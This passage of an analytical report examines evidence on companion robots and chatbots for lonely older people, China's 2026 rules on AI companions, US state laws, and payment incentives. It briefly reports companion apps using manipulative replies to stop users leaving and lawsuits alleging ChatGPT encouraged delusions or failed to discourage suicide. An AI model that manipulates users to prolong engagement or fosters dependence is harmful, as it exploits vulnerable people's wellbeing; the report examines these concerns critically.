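We can't learn much about current chatbots from either analysis. Satake and colleagues found only one study of older people that used a large language model, and they left it out of the average because it didn't report the necessary figures. Only four people had completed its ChatGPT sessions, according to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?* The average of 0.35 therefore comes from older technology, such as Amazon's Echo speakers and early versions of Hyodol. Newer devices hold much better conversations and could help more, but that needs testing.

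### What happened to Hyodol users

The largest recent study of Hyodol, a doll that many local governments in South Korea give to older people, also has no comparison group. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed 278 people in rural and medically underserved areas for about six months. Their average age was 81, 93% lived alone, and half had never been to school. The isolation argument is about people like these, whom surveys of app users almost entirely miss.

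| Measure | At the start | About six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (0–15) | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| People at high risk of depression | 92 | 51 |
| Loneliness (20–80) | 44.0 | 41.3 |

All three changes are too large to be chance, but things other than the doll could also have caused them. The participants received home care visits and remote counseling, and some saw a psychiatrist by video. The season also changed, since the first survey ran from December to March and the second from July to November. Older people in mountain villages may well feel less lonely once winter is over, when the roads are clear and their neighbors are outdoors.

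The fall in the number at high risk is also a net change. The published odds ratio implies that about 60 people left the high-risk group and 19 joined it. Depression scores fluctuate, and people who score high once tend to score lower the next time, even without treatment.

Depression scores fell by 4.7 points among the 21 users who started the most conversations with the doll and by 1.0 among the 22 who started the fewest. Conversation may have helped, or people may have talked more as their mood lifted. Among the 14 participants whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, neither depression nor loneliness changed detectably. That group is too small to rule out a benefit, but these results provide no evidence that the doll can treat depression.

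Jung and colleagues cite an earlier study of Hyodol in which depression also fell among users, but less during the pandemic than before it. A city with more applicants than dolls could easily run a fair test by drawing lots for the first batch and surveying all applicants, including those still waiting, six months later.

### Older chatbot users in Guangzhou

The studies described so far gave people a device. Between March and May 2026, researchers in Guangzhou, China, instead surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over about chatbots they already used (*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*). They counted 168 as companionship users, who had used AI in the previous three months for company or reassurance, to express feelings, or to share their daily experiences. Most of them used Doubao.

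The users had fewer close friends and relatives than the nonusers but were less lonely. The table shows average loneliness on the short UCLA scale, which runs from 3 to 9, adjusted for age, income, education, health, recent bereavement and several other differences.

| Friends and family score (0–30) | Nonusers | Users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (few ties) | 6.7 | 5.1 | −1.6 |
| 16 (typical) | 6.0 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
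| 20 (many ties) | 5.3 | 4.7 | −0.7 |

Among people who didn't use a chatbot, those with few social ties were much lonelier than those with more, but among users they were only slightly lonelier. This is what we would expect if chatbots partly made up for missing company.

However, the gap looks too large to be only an effect of the chatbot. For someone with an average number of ties, using AI for company was associated with 1.2 points less loneliness, while losing someone close in the past year was associated with 0.9 points more. Chatting with Doubao seems unlikely to affect loneliness more than a bereavement does, especially since over a third of the users chatted less than once a week. The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of the human-operated robot in Tokyo.

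Because the researchers questioned people only once, they can't tell whether users became less lonely after they started using a chatbot. Cheerful, curious people may be more likely to try one. People who got no comfort from a chatbot and quit more than three months before the survey would count as nonusers, which makes the remaining users look better off.

Recruitment could also have created some of the gap, because the researchers approached people at six community health centers and at local health activities rather than sampling the city's population at random. Suppose that users and nonusers in Guangzhou are equally lonely, but lonely nonusers go to the health center for company while lonely users stay at home and talk to Doubao. Nonusers surveyed at the center would then be lonelier than users surveyed there. For the same reason, the 39% figure may not reflect how many older people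 across Guangzhou use AI for company. Pew's figure for older Americans was 1%, though its question was much narrower.

The survey also measured users' dependence on AI with statements such as "I find it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI". Each extra point on this five-point scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness. How often people used AI had no clear relationship with loneliness once the researchers accounted for dependence.

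These findings are consistent because the average user scored only 2.7 out of 5 for dependence. By a rough calculation, a user would have to score about 4.3 to be as lonely as a similar nonuser, and few did. But the survey can't show that dependence makes people lonely. For example, a widow who has nobody else to calm her down at night is likely to be lonely and to depend on her companion AI.

### Are the results better than for younger people?

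Older people seem to do better with companion robots and chatbots than younger adults do. Loneliness fell in the Tokyo study and among Hyodol users, and chatbot users in Guangzhou were less lonely than nonusers. In the studies of younger adults, a chatbot worked no better than keeping a journal, and people who used Character.AI for companionship had lower well-being than its other users.

Much of this contrast probably comes from differences in study design. The Canadian student study compared a chatbot with keeping a journal, while the BOCCO emo study didn't compare the robot with another activity, and the robot had human help. The Guangzhou survey compared users with nonusers, whereas everyone in the Character.AI survey was a user. People who seek company on Character.AI could be unhappier than its other users and still be better off than they would have been without it.

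The effects on older people and students could also really differ. An 82-year-old who lives alone may have lost her husband and most of her friends, and may not be able to go out and make new ones. Talking to a robot in the evening probably replaces television for her, while a student talking to a chatbot may be missing dinner with flatmates. In the Tokyo trial, people with a robot saw and phoned others about as often as before, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest change. This reasoning fits Elizabeth Dunn's suggestion that chatbots might do more for isolated older people than for students, and the larger gap among people with few ties in Guangzhou.

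Older people also tend to receive these devices as part of a service. A welfare worker delivers and explains the Hyodol doll, somebody may check its daily reports, and the doll reminds its owner to eat and take her pills. A young person who downloads Character.AI gets none of that. If the visits and reminders account for much of the benefit, a companion app alone will help an older person less than these studies suggest.

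The kind of person who becomes a user may also differ with age. In Guangzhou, users were better educated and more confident with their phones than nonusers, and such people may cope better with old age in other ways. Most young people already use chatbots, so for them, turning to one for company may be more of a sign that something is wrong.

The age groups look alike in which users do badly. The loneliest users in Guangzhou were those who depended on AI to manage their feelings, and among people who came to Character.AI for companionship, those who confided the most had the lowest well-being. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review that isn't limited to older people, concludes that researchers have documented dependence in some groups of users but haven't measured how much harm chatbots cause across the population.

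To find out whether age itself matters, researchers would have to give the same chatbot to 25-year-olds and 80-year-olds who live alone and are equally lonely. They would also have to compare each group with people of the same age who get regular phone calls instead.

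## How do laws and payment rules change what developers are rewarded for?

Few laws on companion AI change whether long conversations make money. American states mainly regulate what chatbots write to children and to people at risk of suicide. China has gone further. Since July 15, 2026, it has prohibited companies from making users of any age dependent on a chatbot.

### What China's rule requires

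The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the rule, known as the Interim Measures, in April 2026. It covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

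Several articles in the law firm City-Yuwa's full translation bear directly on engagement:

- Providers may not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships (Article 8).
- They may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact or induce dependence (Article 10).
- They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors (Article 14).
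- They may not train models on sensitive personal information from chats without separate consent (Article 16).
- They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use (Article 18).
- They must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation to prevent it (Article 19).

Article 19 outlaws most of the manipulative replies to goodbyes that researchers found on Talkie, Replika and other apps. Article 8 will be harder to enforce because, read literally, it requires a regulator to prove pandering, dependence and damaged relationships together, although Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats damage to relationships as a separate violation. Regulators can find heavy use in a company's logs, but even a year of surveys on Character.AI couldn't establish that the app had damaged anyone's friendships.

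The two-hour reminder applies to all users, though Latham & Watkins' summary links it to signs of dependence. Someone who chats for five hours a day in 90-minute sessions will never see the reminder.

Providers must also assess their service's safety and send a report to the provincial regulator when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Small apps aren't exempt, because launching a humanlike service or adding humanlike features also triggers an assessment. The report must cover users' ages and how long they use the service, but Just Security points out that it has no separate category for emotional dependence, the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

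The largest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, and applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. Talkie and Xingye together earned more than twice that per day in 2025. Regulators can also suspend a service, and app stores must refuse to list one that lacks the required filings, so losing access to customers is a much bigger threat to a company than the fine.

China's final rule on AI companions is milder than the December 2025 draft. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a draft that required consent before companies trained models on any user's conversations, made a human take over when a user brought up self-harm, and barred chatbots from imitating older users' relatives. The final rule requires consent only for training on sensitive information, and it tells companies to intervene and alert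 an emergency contact when a user brings up self-harm. It also lets chatbots imitate older users' relatives, and Article 6 encourages companies to develop companionship for older people.

### The personas that disappeared

China's biggest AI companies responded to the country's AI companion rules by removing custom personas, the characters that people could design within a general assistant. Tencent's Yuanbao dropped them on June 30. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance announced on July 3 that Doubao's would go offline on July 15, and that Alibaba announced on July 4 that Qwen would disable its humanlike and user-created personas on July 10.

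The rule still allows adults in China to have an AI partner, so companies didn't have to remove every persona. ByteDance removed the personas from Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users in March, and pointed users to Maoxiang, its separate app for chatting with characters. It probably hoped to keep the main assistant outside the rule's definition and confine the compliance work to a smaller app.

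ByteDance gave people until October 15 to move their characters from Doubao to Maoxiang. The two apps' servers aren't connected, so many users doubted that their characters would be the same after the move, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). It is unclear how many people lost a companion. Doubao had over eight million personas in May 2024, but some users had made several, and others used theirs as tutors or assistants.

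Maoxiang's mode for minors leaves only four characters: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a classical Chinese tutor and a homework helper. But its privacy policy says only that the company "may" verify ages, and a child can register with an adult's ID or phone number. Smaller companion apps also kept running. The shutdowns therefore removed a feature from general assistants and sent the most attached users to apps whose business depends on attachment. Those users have gained little unless these apps do more to prevent dependence than Doubao did.

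### Losing a companion can also hurt

Li, a 24-year-old student from Kunming, spent more than five hours a day with a Doubao persona based on a video game character, and said he had pulled her out of "the spiral of self-doubt". She told Sixth Tone that ByteDance's decision "effectively ended our relationship". Another user, Chen, had modeled a persona on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted and began to value it more than her memories of him. The shutdown caused her grief but didn't end her dependence. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a replacement on another platform.

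Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for such effects in 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which companies shut down or changed a companion AI. They compared posts in the products' Reddit forums from before and after each change, and used other forums to adjust for general trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several of the increases, including the one in suicidal expression, were larger when the change removed more of what sustained the relationship.

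The study probably overstates the harm of a typical change. Do and colleagues included a change only if there was a documented backlash, except when users lost the companion entirely. The mix of people posting may also have changed. If contented users stay silent after a shutdown while upset users post more, the average post will show more distress even if nobody's mental health has worsened.

Companies can reduce the harm by giving notice. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people, especially those who were strongly attached, felt less loss when researchers warned them before ending an interaction with an AI. China's rule requires advance notice where possible but sets no minimum period. It also lets users copy their chat history, though a transcript can't reproduce the model that wrote the replies.

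### Was the rule really about births?

Many Chinese users suspect that the government wants women to give up their AI boyfriends and have children. A 22-year-old designer quoted in Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) thinks the government bans any app that makes women "too engaged to give birth in real life". The Wall Street Journal reported that raising births was a motive. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that regulators worry chatbots "could take people out of the marriage market" (quoted in ThePrint's *China has banned AI companions. Will it help boost fertility rates?*).

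China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, lists addiction to humanlike AI as an ethical risk. As Qian points out, the next risk on the list is that AI will challenge the social order, including traditional views on childbirth.

Yet the rule never mentions marriage or births, and it prohibits virtual partners only for minors. A government mainly trying to raise the birth rate would have more reason to restrict them for women in their twenties and thirties. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese law article on the rule (Dong and Wang, 2026), reports that a 2025 State Council policy even calls for faster development of companion AI apps.

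Concerns about addiction and suicide explain the rule's contents better than concern about births does. China already limits how long minors can play video games, and its policy experts often discuss the Florida boy who killed himself after using Character.AI. Singer and Sheehan described those same motives when they analyzed the draft in February. Concern about births may have added political support, but the published evidence doesn't show that it shaped the rule.

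### What American states chose instead

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know that a user is a minor, they must suggest a break at least every three hours. New York's law, S3008C, similarly requires operators to remind users that they are talking to a computer and to provide referrals to crisis services.

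An earlier version of SB 243, from July 2025, came much closer to regulating engagement. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, and legislators dropped the provision on unpredictable rewards before passing it (The Decoder's *California set to pass first US law on AI companion chatbots*).

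Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, both effective in January 2027, restore part of that idea for minors. Washington's law targets techniques that cause a chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). Examples include pretending to be a romantic partner and presenting purchases as necessary to continue the relationship (IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*). The second example restricts a way of making money, which few of the other rules do.

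Washington's law exempts general virtual assistants, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. But the law covers chatbots that sustain a relationship over several conversations, which ChatGPT can do. How courts interpret the exemption will matter a lot, because most American companion users use ChatGPT.

The federal government has done less. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess and limit their chatbots' risks to young people. By August 2026 the orders had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would ban AI companions for minors.

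Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. If they win, OpenAI will have a stronger reason to prevent those harms, but not necessarily to shorten ordinary conversations.

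Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that manipulates people in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers adults, but losing half an hour's sleep to a chatbot probably wouldn't count as significant harm. Privacy law has had more effect on companion apps so far. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million, partly for failing to verify users' ages. That fine is well over a hundred times the maximum under China's rule.

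### Which incentive does each rule change?

A subscriber's value to a company depends on the monthly fee, the cost of each hour of chat and how soon the subscriber cancels. Most rules affect only one of these, and some affect none. Direct evidence on their effects is scarce because the laws are new.

| Rule | What it changes for the company | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | Very little, since most users know | In a 15-minute experiment, people who knew their companion was AI still felt less lonely |
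| Break reminders | Hours of use | Much stricter limits on gaming in China had no clear effect on heavy play |
| Bans on manipulative tactics | Hours of use, possibly cancellations | Experiments show that the tactics prolong conversations, but not what a ban achieves |
| Age limits | Number of customers | Children can evade them, and losing access distressed some Character.AI users |
| Duty not to foster dependence | What the company may aim for | Large Chinese assistants dropped personas; the effect on dependence is unknown |
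| Liability | Cost of harm that a court can verify | Character.AI restricted minors' chats after lawsuits |

When a break reminder ends a session early, a company that sells profitable advertising loses revenue, while one that charges a flat subscription fee saves on computing. The subscription company therefore has little reason to resist reminders unless they also make people cancel.

In 2023, David Zendle and colleagues studied China's 2019 limits on minors' gaming time. In records covering about seven billion hours of play, they found no credible evidence that heavy play had fallen. The records didn't identify players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among minors. Still, those limits were compulsory, and a reminder that people can dismiss is likely to have less effect.

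Liability works differently because a company pays per violation, not per hour of chat. The Decoder describes California's law as allowing damages of up to $1,000 per incident, but the enacted version makes $1,000 the minimum and lets people with larger losses recover more. Someone has to prove an injury before collecting damages. A $1,000 award would cost Character.AI as much as it earns from about 670 users in a year.

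Only a duty not to foster dependence applies directly to engagement optimization. Chai and Meta chose between versions of their chatbots partly by how much people used them. A company that did this in China would create records that a regulator could use against it. A Chinese law dean quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) predicts that companies will move from maximizing engagement to healthier designs. They could instead keep the same tests and describe the goal as user satisfaction, as companies elsewhere already do. To tell the difference, regulators would need to see which measure a company used to decide whether to release a new model.

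### The case against strict rules

Adults can read novels, watch television or play video games without proving that it does them any good. Defenders of companion AI can reasonably ask why chatbots should have to meet a higher standard. In the year-long Character.AI study, heavier use was associated with only a tiny drop in well-being, and many users said their chatbots helped them. A strict rule would protect a minority by taking away something many people value.

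A ban also does not help people find friends. Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should find ways to support people who seek comfort from AI. The designer quoted in Fortune had used AI for company when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. People like her may move to smaller apps that regulators watch less closely.

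Strict rules can also reduce privacy. To detect dependence, a company has to analyze its users' most intimate conversations. China's rule requires the company to contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user shows clear signs of suicidal intent. That could save lives, but a woman who doesn't want her mother to find out about her suicidal thoughts might not confide them to a chatbot.

Vague rules encourage companies to remove more than the law requires. Dong and Wang criticize the Chinese rule's definitions as imprecise. Singer and Sheehan describe a more exact test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the AI actively recognizes emotions, what it recognizes changes its replies, and it writes in a structured empathetic style. But a good general assistant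 could easily meet the last two when someone mentions that their father has died.

These objections are strong against bans on companions for adults, but much weaker against a rule like Article 19. A person who has said goodnight wants to leave, and a company that lets her go isn't overriding her choice. Limits that users set for themselves don't override their choices either. Such limits reduced use in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's smartphone experiment, even though participants weren't paid to cut back. A law could require companion apps to offer these limits, and users who were happy with their use could leave them off.

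### Paying for less loneliness

Governments and insurers could also change the incentive by paying for better results, such as less loneliness. New York pays a fixed fee of roughly $65 a month for each ElliQ, regardless of how long people talk to it. That is a step in this direction, but the fee is the same whether or not users become less lonely, and an agency that judges the robot by interactions per day still rewards its maker for raising that number.

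A payer could instead reward a measured fall in loneliness. In the earlier example, a redesign that encouraged subscribers to see friends raised monthly churn from 20% to 25% and cost the company $13.50 per customer. If an insurer paid a bonus of more than $13.50 per customer for the resulting fall in loneliness, the redesign would become profitable. The company could then have its app prompt a widower to call his brother, and it wouldn't lose money if he needed the app less.

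One precedent is Reconnections, a program in Worcestershire, England, in which people provided services to lonely older residents. It began in 2015 with money from investors, and public bodies repaid them according to how far participants' loneliness scores fell. A similar contract for companion AI would need safeguards against several ways of earning money without helping anyone.

The simplest way for a company to game a bonus for improving how users feel is to choose when to survey them. If it asked right after each session, it could be paid for relief that is gone by the next day, as seemed to happen in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long study. It could also enroll recently bereaved people, many of whom will feel better in a year anyway, or leave people who quit out of its results.

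Random changes in scores can also cost an insurer money. Suppose it pays $50 for each point by which someone's score falls on the 20-item UCLA scale, and nothing when the score rises. If the product has no effect, and scores change randomly between the two surveys with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average fall is about 0.4 standard deviations, or 2 points, if rises count as zero. The insurer would pay an average of about $100 per person.

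Subtracting rises from falls would solve that problem, but the payment rule would still need a comparison group. In the Tokyo trial, loneliness fell by 3.7 points among people with a robot and by 0.6 points among those without one. At $50 a point, paying for the whole fall would cost $185 per person, including $30 for an improvement that happened without a robot. Paying only for the difference would cost $155.

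A city could provide that comparison by drawing lots among applicants for Hyodol dolls, and independent interviewers could collect the scores. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.2 points, or $62 per person at the same rate. The margin would be larger in a small town's program, where payments would depend largely on chance, so several towns would need to pool their results.

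The choice of measure would also shape the product. A robot could make its owner less likely to say she lacks companionship even as she sees her neighbors less often. If the contract also rewarded time with other people, the maker would have a reason to build something more like Flourish, which suggests activities with others. But the product could also prompt her all day to make pointless phone calls, so the interviewers should ask whether she wanted the contact.

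Such contracts suit older people because health insurers and local governments already buy devices for them. The contracts would reach few of today's companion users, most of whom are under 50 and use general assistants or free apps. Only advertisers and the users themselves currently pay for those conversations.
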